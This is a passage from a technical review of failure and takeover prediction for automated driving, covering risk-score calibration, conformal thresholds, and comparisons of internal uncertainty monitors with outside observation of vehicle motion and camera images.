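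The 30-second limit prevents a predictor from getting credit for an alarm that has been on for most of the trip. Results should include the lead time of every correct alarm, since an average can be misleading. If half the alarms come two seconds before the failure and half come 14 seconds before, the average is eight seconds, but in half the cases the driver has almost no time to react.

Researchers without a test fleet have few suitable recordings. Wang and Zhou offer theirs on request, including a set for comparing takeovers with episodes in which the driver let the assistance continue. Researchers can use these recordings to test whether a predictor can tell the two apart. But the video consists of short clips around takeovers, so they can't measure how many false alarms a predictor raises in an hour of ordinary driving.

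Some trivial rules should also be tested on the same drives. For the BMW data, the obvious rule is to warn below a certain speed, since both the motion predictor and the image predictor depend on low speed. Other rules could warn at every junction, at every left turn or wherever a takeover has happened before. In another setting, the driving command alone predicted many heading errors. Kuhn didn't test speed alone, but his support vector machine reached an AUROC of 0.719 using only the curvature and length of one plan. Each rule should be set to raise as many false alarms per hour as the neural network. If the network then catches only slightly more failures, most of its apparent skill comes from the simple cue.

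### From a score to a threshold

A score is calibrated if it matches how often failures occur. For example, about 70% of the windows scored near 0.7 should precede a failure. To check this, engineers group held-out windows by score and count how many in each group precede a failure. They should do this after averaging and smoothing, because both change the scores. Kuhn treats his network's output as a failure probability, although he notes elsewhere in the thesis that this type of output is not a proper probability.

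Even a score that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set is far too high for the road. Engineers can correct it by converting it to odds and multiplying by the odds of a failure in ordinary driving. With one failure in 360 windows,

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × 1 / 359,

where *s* is the score on the balanced set and *p* the probability on the road. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 2.4%, and a score of 0.99 to 22%. Only above about 0.997 is a failure more likely than not.

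The best threshold also depends on the costs of errors. Let *M* be the cost of a missed failure that a warning would have prevented, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should warn whenever the probability of failure is above about 1%, which corresponds to a score of 0.78. Kuhn's threshold of 0.45 for the motion predictor looks only slightly cautious on the balanced set, where it implies that a miss is 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. At one failure an hour, the same threshold implies that a miss is about 440 times as bad, assuming the scores are calibrated.

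Whether a predictor is worth using at all also depends on the loss from a miss, *M*, and from a falsely flagged window, *F*. If the predictor catches 86% of failures at a false positive rate of 15%, the expected loss in an hour with one failure is 0.14*M* + 54*F*. Without warnings it is *M*, and with a permanent warning it is 359*F*. The predictor is better than both if a miss is between about 63 and 2,200 times as bad as a falsely flagged window. The ratio may well be in that range if a miss means a crash and a warning only requires the driver to look up, but this is much less likely if each warning stops the car in traffic. People will disagree about the exact ratio, but stating it at least lets others criticize the choice of threshold.

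### Limiting missed failures with conformal prediction

Engineers may prefer to fix the share of failures they are willing to miss. A threshold that catches 95% of recorded failures isn't guaranteed to catch 95% of future ones. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, provides this kind of guarantee using failures the predictor didn't see in training.

Suppose an engineer has 99 such failures and sorts them by risk score. If the next failure is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among them. The engineer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The next failure goes unflagged only if its score falls in one of the five lowest positions, so the probability of a miss is at most 5%. In general, a threshold at the *k*-th lowest of *n* scores limits this probability to

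*k* / (*n* + 1).

With 19 failures, a threshold at the lowest score gives a miss rate of exactly 5%. With fewer, the predictor must warn all the time to guarantee that rate.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on recordings from Boston and Singapore and on a larger set from Lyft. A neural network forecast the movements of other vehicles, and the system warned when one was likely to come too close. Setting the threshold took about 50 to 70 unsafe examples. Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false positive rate on the Boston and Singapore recordings was well below 1%. A close approach between two vehicles is probably much easier to forecast than a disengagement, so a takeover predictor is unlikely to do as well.

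The guarantee covers only misses. In a second experiment, with a robot picking up objects, Luo and colleagues replaced the risk score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system warned in 90% to 95% of the harmless cases. With the original score and a 5% limit, it warned in 11% of them. A useless predictor can therefore meet the guarantee, so any report of the guarantee has to include the false alarm rate.

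Because the threshold depends only on the failures, the guarantee holds at any base rate, which Luo and colleagues confirmed by removing safe examples. But the guarantee requires future failures to resemble the recorded ones. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old failures and the new one is equally likely. Several sequences from one drive usually violate this condition, so Luo and colleagues drew only one example from each recorded scene. A software update or a move to another city can also violate it. Luo and colleagues point out that recalibrating takes few new examples. An early prototype can supply these quickly, but a car that disengages once every 11,000 miles would have to drive 550,000 miles to supply 50.

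The limit is also an average over all conditions. If 10% of failures happen in rain, a predictor can catch 99% of failures in dry weather and only 60% in rain, and still catch 95% overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for rain if they have enough recorded failures in rain.

The 5% limit is also an average over the sets of failures an engineer might have collected, and *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) shows that many individual predictors exceed their limit. In the example with 99 failures, the true miss rate would typically lie between 2% and 10%, and it would be above 5% in more than four cases out of ten. If the failures are independent, setting the threshold at the second-lowest score would keep the true rate below 5% with about 96% confidence, but it would also cause more false alarms. *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic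 safety guarantees* (2020) uses a similar limit with 99% confidence to predict the manoeuvres of other vehicles on highways. The paper concludes that the miss rate is not yet low enough for real driving, although a missed manoeuvre doesn't necessarily lead to a crash.

A car issues ten scores a second, so engineers also have to decide what a guarantee for a whole drive should cover. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the limit on misses from single moments to complete runs. If 10% of runs become unsafe and the system misses at most 5% of those, at most 0.5% of all runs become unsafe without a warning. For takeovers, engineers could calibrate with the highest score recorded at least two seconds before each event. A later warning would then count as a miss, so the guarantee would include a minimum lead time.

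*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) limits false alarms instead and needs only successful runs. In the simplest version of its method, the engineer takes the highest score from each run. With 99 successful drives, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest of these scores means that at most 5% of similar drives will have any false alarms. This directly limits how often drivers are disturbed, but measuring how many failures the predictor misses still requires recorded failures.

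## Outside observation compared with internal monitoring in experiments

Engineers can also take a risk score from inside the driving system and test it the same way as one from outside. Experiments comparing the two give conflicting results, and much of the conflict arises because some of the monitors were trained on recorded failures and others were not.

### How internal monitors work

The simplest internal signal is a classifier's confidence in its own answer. The last layer of a classification network produces a number *z* for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

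*P*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ), summed over all classes *k*.

If the network produces 4 for "car", 2 for "van" and 0 for "bus", the scores are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. They look like probabilities, but training rewards the network for scores as close to 1 as possible, and they often stay high when the answer is wrong. Kuhn describes a common correction called temperature scaling, which divides every *z* by a constant greater than 1. With a constant of 2, the scores become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the network still answers "car", but with less confidence. Temperature scaling can bring the average score closer to the average success rate, but a right answer and a wrong one with the same raw numbers still get the same score.

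A network that outputs a steering angle usually provides no confidence score. Engineers can still estimate its uncertainty by collecting several predictions for the same image and measuring how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout obtains these predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but if they leave it on, each pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction.

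Kuhn reproduces an example in which a digit classifier receives a "1" rotated by increasing amounts. For the upright digit, most of 100 passes return 1. For a partly rotated one, the answers are divided among 1, 5 and 7, but many individual passes have a softmax score of 0.8 or more, so a single pass would not have revealed the problem. However, running 100 passes per image can take too long for a large network in a moving car.

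A deep ensemble gets its answers from several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. For *N* steering angles *s*ᵢ with mean *s̄*, the uncertainty is the variance:

Var = (1 / *N*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)².

Here are two invented cases with five networks:

| Situation | Steering angles | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane | 2.0°, 2.5°, 1.5°, 2.2°, 1.8° | 2.0° | 0.12 |
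| Fork in the road | 12°, −8°, 10°, −9°, 5° | 2.0° | 78.8 |

The mean is the same in both cases, but a car that followed it at the fork would drive towards the divider. The variance differs between the cases, but it doesn't measure error. If a misleading road marking led all five networks to steer at 12°, the variance would be zero even though the car would leave its lane.

Other methods use the latent representation directly. Engineers fit a probability distribution to the latent representations of training data, then use the negative logarithm of a new representation's probability density as its novelty score. For a single latent number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 0.5 scores 1.04 and a value of 4 scores 8.92. Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, so the distribution is usually a mixture of many bell curves. Like SelfOracle's reconstruction error,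 the score measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. It can also misjudge unfamiliarity. Kuhn cites work by Nalisnick and colleagues in which density models gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the latent representation as input and learns from cases labelled "failure" or "success". It is the internal counterpart of the Munich predictors, which use the same kind of training but a different input. It is the only method described here that needs recorded failures.

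### Crash warnings from dropout

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, ran an early test of uncertainty as a crash warning in the Udacity driving simulator. They applied dropout to two networks that steered the car at about 15 miles per hour. One network output a steering angle, and the other chose among 200 quarter-degree intervals. A desktop computer ran every image through the network 128 times and kept up with the simulator's six images a second.

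The network that chose among intervals let them calculate mutual information, which separates disagreement between passes from indecision within each pass. With the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* as the measure of indecision,

mutual information = *H*(average of all passes) − average *H* of the single passes.

Suppose the only options are left and right. If every pass gives each option 50%, both terms are 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. If half the passes give 99% to left and the other half give 99% to right, the average is still 50% each, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is about 0.64. A high value means that the passes produce confident but conflicting predictions, which suggests that the training data did not determine what to do in this situation.

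Michelmore and colleagues labelled 200 images by hand, according to whether the chosen steering angle would take the car off the road. Mutual information identified the unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the variance of the other network's angles. They also recorded uncertainty before crashes and before normal driving. Mutual information predicted crashes best three seconds ahead, with a true positive rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 28%.

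Kuhn describes this result in two ways. In one passage, Kuhn writes that a crash followed within five seconds in 73% of the cases in which the variance passed a threshold. In another, Kuhn writes that the method predicted crashes three seconds ahead with a true positive rate of 73%. The second description is correct about the lead time and about the percentage, which is the share of crashes that were flagged. Both passages attribute the figure to the variance, but it was obtained with mutual information.

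The five seconds probably come from the peaks in mutual information, which occurred between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before the crashes. For five crashes, Michelmore and colleagues also list when the signal first passed the threshold, which was 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before the crash. The earliest crossings are weak evidence, since more than a quarter of uneventful moments were also above the threshold.

### The Munich test

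Kuhn used this work as a reference for his own predictors. He trained the same type of steering network five times on the BMW recordings, with different starting weights, and took the variance of the five predicted steering angles as the risk score. He preferred an ensemble to dropout because it had performed better in earlier research and needs only five passes.

| Predictor | Trained on failures | AUROC | Accuracy | Time per prediction |
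|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | No | 0.635 | 63.1% | 81.4 ms |
| Vehicle motion | Yes | 0.846 | 78.2% | 3.8 ms |
| Camera images (ResNet50) | Yes | 0.917 | 83.6% | 59.5 ms |

Seven seconds before a takeover, the ensemble was right about half of the failure sequences, no better than guessing. It improved closer to the takeover but remained much less accurate than the other two.

The ensemble was in practice another outside method, because it was not part of BMW's driving system and needed only camera images and recorded steering angles. Its five networks never drove the car. They estimated its steering from the images, and their variance measured their own uncertainty. If BMW's object detector had given a cyclist a low confidence score, the ensemble would have had no access to it. This result is therefore not evidence against internal monitoring, and it remains unknown how well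 the uncertainty of BMW's own software would have predicted the takeovers.

The training was also unequal, because the motion and image predictors had learned from about 2,000 takeovers, while the ensemble had learned only how to steer. Kuhn attributes much of the gap to the failure data, but acknowledges that a method without such data is easier to apply to a new system. A fairer comparison would use an LSTM trained on three seconds of the five steering angles, with the same failure labels. A probe on BMW's own perception network would be better still.

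His choice of variance may have weakened the ensemble further, since variance was also the poorer signal in the simulator. Like the test of steering disagreement, the ensemble could not detect the many urban failures that involve no steering error.

### Monitors inside a simulated lane-keeping system

A series of simulator studies by Andrea Stocco, Paolo Tonella and colleagues avoids both problems. The internal signals come from the network that is driving, and none of the monitors learns from failures, because their thresholds are all set using normal driving. The outside method in these comparisons is SelfOracle, the autoencoder that flags unfamiliar camera images.

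The first internal monitoring method compared with outside observation used attention maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the steering network. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) builds on the idea that unusual maps accompany unusual driving conditions. It turns each map into a risk score, either by averaging the map's pixels or by measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. In the experiments, failures came from bad weather, poor light and defects that the researchers deliberately introduced into the steering networks. ThirdEye predicted 98% of these failures, up to three seconds ahead, and outperformed an earlier failure predictor.

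*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* then tested dropout and ensembles against both ThirdEye and SelfOracle. It reused more than 70 simulations from the ThirdEye work, which included over 250 failures. The uncertainty methods detected 6% to 15% more failures than the two older monitors, several seconds in advance. Ensembles detected most failures without false alarms, even with relatively few networks, and were fast enough to run during driving.

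ThirdEye must have caught fewer than 98% of failures under the later study's conditions, because no monitor could beat that rate by 6%. These detection rates therefore depend a lot on the threshold and on the time window in which an alarm counts.

The best uncertainty method reached an *F*₃ score of 94%. This score combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of failures caught, and gives recall much more weight:

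*F*₃ = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*).

A monitor that catches 93% of failures with no false alarms scores 0.94, only slightly more than the 0.91 it would score if it caught every failure but half of its alarms were false. The absence of false alarms is therefore the more impressive result.

These studies are good evidence that a driving network's own uncertainty is more useful for predicting failures than the unfamiliarity of its camera images. They are weaker evidence about outside observation in general, because SelfOracle does not use the car's motion or lane position and was trained without examples of failures. A defect inside the steering network leaves the camera image unchanged at first, so an image monitor cannot detect it until the car starts to go off course. The simulated task also suits internal monitoring unusually well, because one network did all the driving and its uncertainty therefore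 covered the whole system. A car with separate perception, planning and control has no single measure of uncertainty like this.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did use failure labels for both outside observation and internal monitoring. They trained the same type of failure predictor on camera images and on a steering network's saliency maps, which are heat maps much like ThirdEye's. A steering error of more than five degrees counted as a failure.

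| Steering wheel angle | Failures caught with saliency maps | Failures caught with camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The internal maps helped most in gentle curves and made no difference in sharp ones. Mohseni and colleagues report no false positive rates, so part of the gain could come from a predictor that warned more often. They call the results preliminary. They didn't train a predictor on both inputs at once, so it is unclear whether the maps contain anything that the camera images lack. The predictor had only 54,000 images to learn from, and the maps may have helped because the steering network had already detected the edges of the road.

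### Testing internal and outside inputs together

In September 2026, Advani and colleagues published the most direct comparison so far. They tested internal and outside inputs separately and then together, using the same failure labels and the same type of small neural network. They mainly studied VAD, the end-to-end planner with a latent representation of 512 numbers, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives.

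A frame counted as a failure if VAD's planned positions over the next three seconds were on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if the plan hit another road user whom the human had avoided. By this definition, 1,606 of the 5,119 test frames (31%) were failures.

| Input to the monitor | Trained on failures | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of VAD's camera features | No | 0.500 | 0.312 |
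| Novelty of VAD's bird's-eye-view features | No | 0.526 | 0.320 |
| Vehicle state and driving command | Yes | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Planned trajectory and driving command | Yes | 0.815 | 0.666 |
| Latent planning representation | Yes | 0.844 | 0.712 |
| Vehicle state, planned trajectory and command | Yes | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| Latent representation, vehicle state, trajectory and command | Yes | 0.890 | 0.823 |

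Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, and guessing would give about 0.31.

The latent probe clearly beat vehicle state and command, at 0.844 against 0.753, and also beat the planned trajectory and command. Only vehicle state combined with the planned trajectory did better, and the planned trajectory is a system output that the manufacturer has to make available. The audit therefore supports monitoring without access to the network's internals, but not from vehicle motion alone.

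No monitor in the audit learned from raw camera images, which were the best single input in the BMW recordings. The combination of images and motion, which worked very well in those recordings, remains untested against a latent probe.

Rejecting the riskiest 20% of plans lowers the failure rate among the remaining frames from 31.4% to 20.0% with the latent probe, 17.1% with vehicle state and trajectory, and 17.6% with everything combined. A perfect monitor would lower it to 14.2%, because there are more failures than rejected frames.

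Vehicle state and planned trajectory probably work so well together because each helps interpret the other. A plan to cover 30 metres in three seconds is ordinary for a car travelling at 10 metres per second, but a car travelling at 4 metres per second would have to accelerate at 4 metres per second squared for the whole three seconds, which is a sign that something is wrong.

Speed also matters because some of the failures the audit counts are just differences in speed from the human driver. If VAD plans to drive 10% faster than the human, its planned positions are 2.6 metres off on average at 15 metres per second, which counts as a failure, but only 0.9 metres off at 5 metres per second, which doesn't. After three seconds, the planned position was more than 1 metre off along the road in 79% of the frames, compared with 32% to the side.

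### Marginal and incremental value

Advani and colleagues distinguish a signal's marginal value (how well it predicts failure by itself) from its incremental value (how much it improves a monitor that already has other information). The latent representation has a high marginal value, but adding it to vehicle state and trajectory lowered the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.890, so it had no incremental value in this test.

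A signal's marginal value (how well it predicts failures on its own) can differ from its incremental value (how much it improves predictions made from other signals) because signals overlap. If the latent representation reflects the car's speed, a probe can use the speed to predict failures, but this adds nothing to a monitor that already has the speedometer reading. If the audit had used only vehicle state or only the trajectory as the baseline, the latent probe would have outperformed it, and internal access would have looked necessary. The studies of saliency and attention maps also establish marginal value, but the incremental value of those maps is still unknown.

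The audit measured how much a small network can extract from a limited number of examples. The small decrease doesn't mean that internal signals do harm, since adding 512 inputs to 24 gives a network many more opportunities to learn accidental patterns. It also doesn't mean that the representation contains less information than the trajectory, since VAD computes the trajectory from it. Advani and colleagues deliberately chose simple probes and accept that a more elaborate monitor might find something theirs missed.

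Judging a plan by its distance from the human's path is circular, so the audit includes two failures that depend on things outside the 24 numbers. These are contact with the edge of the road, which occurred in 15% of frames, and a gap of less than 1 metre to a vehicle or pedestrian, which occurred in 13%.

| Type of failure | Latent representation | Vehicle state, trajectory and command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
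| Average distance from human path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways distance above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading error above 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Contact with road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Gap to other road users below 1 m | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

The values are AUROCs. For contact with the road edge, the monitor without internal access still performed better, even though it had no map. The circular definition therefore can't explain its whole advantage. For small gaps, the two monitors performed about equally, and neither performed well. Internal signals ought to help most with small gaps, because VAD internally represents the other road users and the 24 numbers don't. Advani and colleagues also gave another monitor VAD's internal data on the 32 road users that VAD had detected with the most confidence, and that monitor's AUROC was 0.697. They give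 no result for both inputs combined, so how much combining them would help with small gaps is unknown.

An alternative that needs no trained monitor is to calculate the gaps directly from the planned trajectory and the detected objects, as Argus does.

### The effect of turns

The high values for heading errors are misleading for both kinds of monitor, because recognising a turn from the driving command was enough to reach 0.795, and within sharp turns all the monitors were close to chance.

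The same effect is milder for sideways errors. They occurred on 25% of nearly straight paths and 53% of strongly curved ones, and the best AUROC on the curved paths was about 0.70, compared with 0.909 overall. An overall AUROC above 0.9 therefore overstates how well a monitor would perform at a junction, whether or not it reads the network's internals. The choice between the two approaches should depend on results within turns, where this audit found little difference.

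### Lane maps

The audit's second subject was the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet, which counted as failing when its error exceeded the half-metre limit. A probe on the latent representation reached an AUROC of 0.780. A monitor that used only the finished lane map reached 0.825, based on 167 numbers describing features such as lane length, curvature and width. Some signs of failure, such as two lanes on top of each other, are visible in the map itself.

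Adding the latent representation to these 167 numbers changed the AUROC by −0.014. Advani and colleagues resampled the test data 2,000 times to estimate how much of this could be chance, and got a 95% interval of −0.035 to +0.008. Across five training runs, the average change was +0.006, with an interval of −0.016 to +0.027. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least with these probes. Another way of combining the two monitors raised the AUROC by 0.007, and after rejecting the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest was 32.78% instead of 32.86%.

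This is weaker evidence for outside observation than the result for VAD, because the 167 numbers include LaneSegNet's confidence scores, which count as internal monitoring. A test without the confidence scores would show how much the lane geometry contributes.

LaneSegNet also provides a cleaner measure of how much failure labels help. On the same bird's-eye-view features, the novelty score had an AUROC of 0.729 and a probe trained on failures had 0.773. On camera features, the values were 0.679 and 0.753. Labels thus added 0.04 to 0.07 with the input held constant. This supports the suspicion that the Munich ensemble did worse partly because it was trained without failure examples, although the gap there was much wider.

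### The remaining case for internal signals

The audit is a preprint covering two models, both run on recorded drives. VAD's plans never moved a car, so its small errors couldn't build up, and a planned contact with the road edge may not have led to a real one. The nuScenes recordings also favour vehicle state as a predictor of failure. Advani and colleagues note that AD-MLP, a planner that uses only the car's own motion, performs competitively on them. On roads where the right plan depends more on other traffic, vehicle state might predict fewer failures and internal signals might predict more.

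Two systems from 2025 support the case for internal monitoring. RiskMonitor, by Ziliang Xiong and colleagues, uses internal data from two end-to-end planners, VAD and UniAD, about the planned path and the movements of other road users. It predicts when the plan will incur a collision loss, a penalty for conflicts with other road users. Advani and colleagues describe RiskMonitor as the closest predecessor of their own VAD probe. They accept that such work shows planning representations are useful, but say that earlier research left their incremental value largely unexplored. RiskMonitor's task resembles their test of small gaps, the only test in which the latent probe did not perform worse.

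REDOUBT, by Shuguang Wang and colleagues, combines two internal signals for motion planning. One detects when latent representations move away from those of the training data, and the other measures the uncertainty of the output. The audit was poorly suited to showing the benefit of the first signal, because its training and test frames came from the same collection of drives, leaving little novelty to detect. The novelty score's AUROC of about 0.5 for VAD therefore does not show how it would respond to a new country or a damaged camera.

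Advani and colleagues report that, in research on trajectory prediction by Wiederer and colleagues (2023), density in latent space detected new kinds of scene, while a model trained on past errors better predicted how large an error would be. This suggests that the two methods suit different tasks. A useful next experiment would run VAD in a city missing from its training data and check whether adding a novelty score to the 24-number monitor catches failures that the monitor alone would miss.

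## Which failures each approach can and cannot detect

AUROC summarises performance across all the failures in a test set, so two monitors with the same score can miss different ones. Kuhn sorts failures by origin. The model may be inadequate, for instance if it has learned to recognise cars and bicycles separately and the scene contains a bicycle on the roof of a car. The input may be ambiguous or damaged, as when raindrops cover the lens. The scene may also be unlike the training data (out-of-distribution), as when there is an animal on the road and the training data contained none.

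This grouping helps engineers decide what to repair. To choose a monitor, they also need to know where the first warning sign appears and how long before the failure.

### Confident errors in familiar scenes

Suppose a driving system often misjudges the speed of oncoming cars when it turns left, but its uncertainty score stays low each time. The car's motion also looks normal until the turn has begun. A predictor trained on takeovers at such junctions could warn several seconds earlier, because the camera images already show the upcoming left turn across traffic.

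The Munich group's main argument for learning from failures is that recorded takeovers make it possible to recognise a problematic situation "even if the car is overconfident about it", as Steinbach says in Hurley's interview. Kuhn adds that any critical error that uncertainty estimates miss will end up as a recorded failure, so the two methods complement each other.

The argument holds mainly for manual disengagements, since a driver's decision to take over doesn't depend on the software's confidence, but low confidence can trigger an automatic disengagement.

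The predictor also needs enough examples of each kind of error. If a particular confident error caused 0.5% of the 2,549 takeovers in the BMW data, there would be about 13 examples of it, with about 10 in the training set. An image network is unlikely to learn a reliable pattern from so few.

Kuhn's claim that the predictor is not susceptible to overconfidence is true of the driving system's overconfidence, which has no effect on the labels. But the predictor is also a neural network with a softmax output, so it could give a wrong risk estimate with high confidence in a scene unlike any in its training data.

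The argument from overconfidence supports training on failures, whatever input the predictor uses. A probe that reads the driving network's latent representation can learn from the same takeovers as a model-agnostic predictor, and its labels would be just as independent of the software's confidence. Overconfidence therefore justifies distrusting a raw uncertainty score, but it is a weak reason to avoid internal signals altogether.

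Recorded failures also cannot cover a kind of failure that has never occurred, as Steinbach acknowledges in the interview. When a new scene causes a takeover, the recording becomes training data and the predictor can help the next time, but the first encounter remains difficult.

### Hesitation in complex traffic

Hesitation is probably the easiest failure to predict from outside the driving software, because it affects how the car moves. At a crowded junction, the planner may switch repeatedly between waiting and going. The car then slows down, brakes again or makes small steering corrections, and motion sensors record these movements. Inside the software, detection scores may drop as vehicles hide one another, and the planner may rate several plans almost equally.

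Changing plans and internal signs should appear before the car's motion changes, which fits the early advantage of planned trajectories in the BMW results.

The same movements can also mean different things on different roads. Steinbach's example is repeated braking, which may be ordinary in warm weather but a sign of an approaching takeover on ice. The camera images may not show the ice, and internal signals help only if the driving software estimates the road's grip. Comparing wheel speeds with the car's speed would reveal slipping without access to the software, but only after it had begun.

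Kuhn describes a related method by Hallac and colleagues, who compressed one second of a car's sensor and motion data into a short list of numbers. Risky situations produced distinctive numbers, so the method could predict hard braking three seconds ahead. Kuhn objects that the method cannot detect a danger that the car misses, because the car would not brake for it.

### Objects the system never detects

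If the perception software fails to detect a fallen motorcyclist, the car keeps driving smoothly towards him. Its speed is steady, its successive plans are consistent, and the object list contains nothing unusual, so none of these signals reveals the failure. Confidence scores don't reveal it either, because the software assigns them only to objects it detects.

The camera image may still contain enough information to reveal the error. In work that Kuhn summarises, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict where an object detector had missed objects in KITTI, a collection of German street scenes. The model found over 81% of the missed objects (recall), and over 81% of its warnings were correct (precision). It learned from labelled detection errors, which are much more specific than takeovers. A takeover predictor would probably respond only if the whole scene resembled earlier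 failures.

Comparing parts of the system can also reveal missed objects. Ramanagopal and colleagues looked for inconsistencies between an object detector and a tracker, which follows objects from one image to the next, and between the two cameras of a stereo pair. The tracker comparison might have helped when the Autoware van lost the bus ahead, because the software had already detected it. If the detector had never found the bus, the tracker would have had nothing to follow, and only another camera, radar or lidar could have revealed the error.

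Experiments that compare internal and outside monitors provide little evidence about this kind of failure. Advani and colleagues point out that their lane-mapping test measured errors only for lanes that the network had matched to real ones, so a lane missing from the map did not add to the error.

### Unfamiliar surroundings

A motion-based predictor can miss a failure when the driving system does not detect that it has entered an environment it cannot handle. Suppose the system approaches a reversible lane that is closed in its direction, and its training data included no such lanes. If it treats the lane as open, it drives at a steady 50 km/h, as in thousands of uneventful recordings. The predictor would give a low risk score, and the first unusual movement might come when the driver swerves to avoid an oncoming car. If the system did detect the problem and slowed down, its motion would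 be more informative.

The closed-lane signal is visible to a takeover predictor that reads camera images, but the predictor has never learned what it means, so its score could be high or low. Kuhn discusses out-of-distribution detection but leaves it out of his own methods. He reasons that new input can make any model fail, so detecting it is largely independent of the particular model.

Novelty detectors are better suited to this problem, and engineers can build them with or without internal access. Kuhn describes an experiment by Richter and Roy with a small robotic car that had learned to drive in the hallways of certain buildings. An autoencoder trained on images of those buildings detected every unfamiliar hallway. The car then switched to a slower, safer way of driving and avoided collisions. However, the new buildings often looked drastically different, for example with floors of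 another colour. Kuhn notes that unfamiliar road scenes tend to differ less from familiar ones, often only by an unknown object.

Filos and colleagues instead used disagreement within an ensemble of trajectory planners. According to Kuhn, their method detected 97.5% of the trajectories that would have led to a crash in changed conditions. This internal signal is closer to the driving task than image novelty is, since planners can agree on a safe path through a street that looks new. The method still fails if all the planners make the same mistake, which they might well do at the closed lane.

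### Degraded sensors

Dirt, glare or a defective camera changes the image immediately but can leave the car's motion unchanged for several seconds, especially on a straight road. Sensor data therefore give a better early warning of these problems than the car's motion does.

Kuhn summarises two experiments on detecting faulty or unfamiliar camera images. Jatzkowski and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise overexposed driving images, which classified 97% of the test images correctly. Amini and colleagues used a single network that chose a steering angle and also reconstructed the camera image from its internal representation. It flagged all test images from a malfunctioning camera and 97% of those taken at times of day missing from its training data. Amini's network needed no examples of broken cameras, whereas Jatzkowski's had to be trained on overexposed images. Kuhn thinks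 training a network for every possible fault would soon become too complex.

The failures an outside monitor can detect also depend on which camera it uses. If there is dirt on the driving system's lens, a monitor that shares that camera receives images that show the dirt but may hide an obstacle behind it. A monitor with its own clean camera can detect the obstacle but not the dirt, so detecting both problems requires images from both cameras.

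Kuhn also tested one monitor per sensor, each predicting how well an object detector would perform with that sensor alone. Giving less weight to sensors with poor predicted performance improved a multi-sensor detector by 4.6%. This reweighting helps only if another sensor still has a usable view.

### Sudden events

Some failures develop too quickly for a long warning. A pedestrian who emerges from between parked cars may become visible only 1.5 seconds before reaching the path of an approaching car, which at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in that time. Until the pedestrian becomes visible, neither a camera nor the driving software has any direct evidence of them, so access to the software's internal state does not reveal them any earlier.

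Research on accident prediction suggests that visible movement can give about two seconds of warning. Kuhn cites Chan and colleagues, who trained a network on dashcam videos from the internet and predicted accidents that far ahead with a mean average precision of 74%. Two seconds may be enough for automatic braking, but it is much less than seven seconds.

An earlier warning would have to rely on the type of place, such as a narrow street lined with parked cars, and nearly all such warnings would be false alarms.

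### A fault between perception and planning

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha describe a failure that arose between two modules. They ran openpilot in the CARLA simulator on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with five other vehicles, and varied the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which happened in about one in 10,000 runs.

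In one crash, openpilot had located the car ahead with little uncertainty before direct sunlight blinded the camera. The perception software then correctly gave a high uncertainty for that car's position, but its best estimate also moved far forward. The planner did not allow enough for the uncertainty and calculated a trajectory that would have been safe if the estimate had been right. Openpilot accelerated into the car.

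The experiment included no failure predictors, so we can only infer which monitor would have warned, and when. A limit on perception uncertainty would probably have triggered first, when the glare began and before the car accelerated. A check of the planned trajectory against the estimated position would have found nothing wrong, because the same error affected both. A predictor that compares successive plans might have reacted to the sudden change from following to accelerating.

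An image autoencoder might also have reacted when the glare began, if its training images contained little glare. Kuhn's image predictor is harder to judge. Its difference images would clearly show the start of the glare but not steady glare, and the predictor could have learned to recognise this change only if its training data included takeovers in similar glare.

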